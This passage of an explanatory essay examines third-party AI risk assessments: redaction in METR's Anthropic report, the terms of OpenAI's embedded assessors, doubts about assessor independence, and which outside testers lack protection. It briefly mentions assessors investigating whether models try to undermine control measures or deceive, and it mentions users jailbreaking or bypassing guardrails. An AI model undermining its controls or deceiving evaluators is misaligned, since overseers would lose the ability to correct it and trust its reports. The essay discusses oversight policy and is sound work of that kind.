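METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much a redaction can remove. It examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to METR, Anthropic could redact *any* non-public information in the report. That is much broader than the categories in the October announcement, though the assessment may have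 had separate terms. METR listed the important evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing but must trust METR's reading of it.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four "embedded assessors": Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks and terms differ.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the measures meant to control them. Apollo will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the pilot's terms, which allow OpenAI to ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information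 or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the nonprofit six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce accepts no payment for the work.

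METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.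 Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise.

Other critics doubt that assessors can be independent of a company that decides whether to give them access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has, and that it has close ties to the people it assesses. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges was writing a month before Anthropic announced METR's terms, and couldn't have known how much freedom to publish they would give METR. But the terms don't address the objection that Anthropic could end the arrangement.

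METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. This removes one source of pressure, but METR could still lose that access. In METR's list of past assessments, the entries marked "no company involvement" are for models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. Entries for models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 are marked as partnerships.

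Embedded assessors can examine training records and unreleased models, which customers cannot access through their accounts. But a handful of people doing that work will have little time to check how a released model treats teachers, artists or political candidates.

### Who is left without a route?

Most people who might find a fault in a model are not specialists in hacking or biology, and do not work for METR.

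| Person | How they can test | Where they can report | What they lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student testing political bias | Ordinary account, perhaps with research credits | Company feedback channels | Protection from a mistaken sanction |
| Journalist | Ordinary account | Company feedback channels, or a published article | Permission to jailbreak a model and publish the result |
| Artist checking for copied work | Ordinary account | Company feedback channels | A bounty or access scheme that covers copying |
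| Ordinary user who stumbles on a flaw | No further testing needed | Feedback buttons or email | Protection if they had bypassed a guardrail |
| Critic the company dislikes | Ordinary account, or a public bounty for listed flaws | Same as anyone else | An independent decision on applications |

Ordinary users are served best, because anyone can report a bad answer to Anthropic, by email or through a button in its products, without applying first.

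A student who asks a model thousands of political questions may not need to bypass any filters, so a programme that relaxes them wouldn't help. The danger is that the provider mistakes the questions for distillation or preparation for an influence campaign. Research credits would pay for the questions but wouldn't prevent that mistake.

The journalist could join a private bounty, but would need the company's permission to publish the most newsworthy result. The artist is in the same position as Reid Southen, who lost his Midjourney account after producing near-copies of film stills. OpenAI's safety bounty can cover unlisted flaws that harm users, but someone harmed by a copied picture may never have used the product.

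Critics who are refused access would struggle to tell whether the company had a good reason. A company could reject a hostile researcher for lack of experience and accept a friendly one with the same record, or it could leave the critic's application unanswered. Longpre and colleagues complained in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that researchers had to wait for "unresponsive researcher access programs" or risk their accounts. The quick decisions in Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, where the applicants are paying customers, suggest that companies can respond faster when they have a commercial reason to.

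### What vetting can and cannot replace

The benefits of vetting outweigh its drawbacks when the answers are dangerous. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a programme that relaxes filters, and 50 of them are abusers. If the company accepts 80 percent of the honest applicants and 10 percent of the abusers, it admits 760 honest participants and 5 abusers, so the share of abusers falls from 5 percent to 0.7 percent. The company could reasonably give this group answers that it would be reckless to give everyone.

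In the same invented example, the programme rejects 190 honest people and 45 abusers, so the share of abusers rises to 19 percent among those rejected. If the company then treats a lack of approval as a warning sign, the programme will make life harder for the honest testers it rejected. The same could happen to people who never applied because no programme covered their subject. Until a provider knows how many honest testers its programmes miss, it should give little weight to a person's lack of approval.

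Approved access programmes and general protection also solve different problems. To get working attack code for testing a company's defences, a specialist needs the provider to relax a filter, which it can't safely do for everyone who asks. The student, the artist and Joel can work with the filters on. They need the provider to ask for an explanation before it closes their accounts, and it can do this for everyone without first deciding whom to trust.

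Providers could also limit the harm done by unanswered applications. For tests whose answers would not be dangerous, a provider could promise that an applicant who hears nothing within 30 days may run the study as described, with the filters on. Feffer and colleagues left several companies' models out of their study of red-teaming instructions because nobody replied, and such a promise might have allowed them to include those models.
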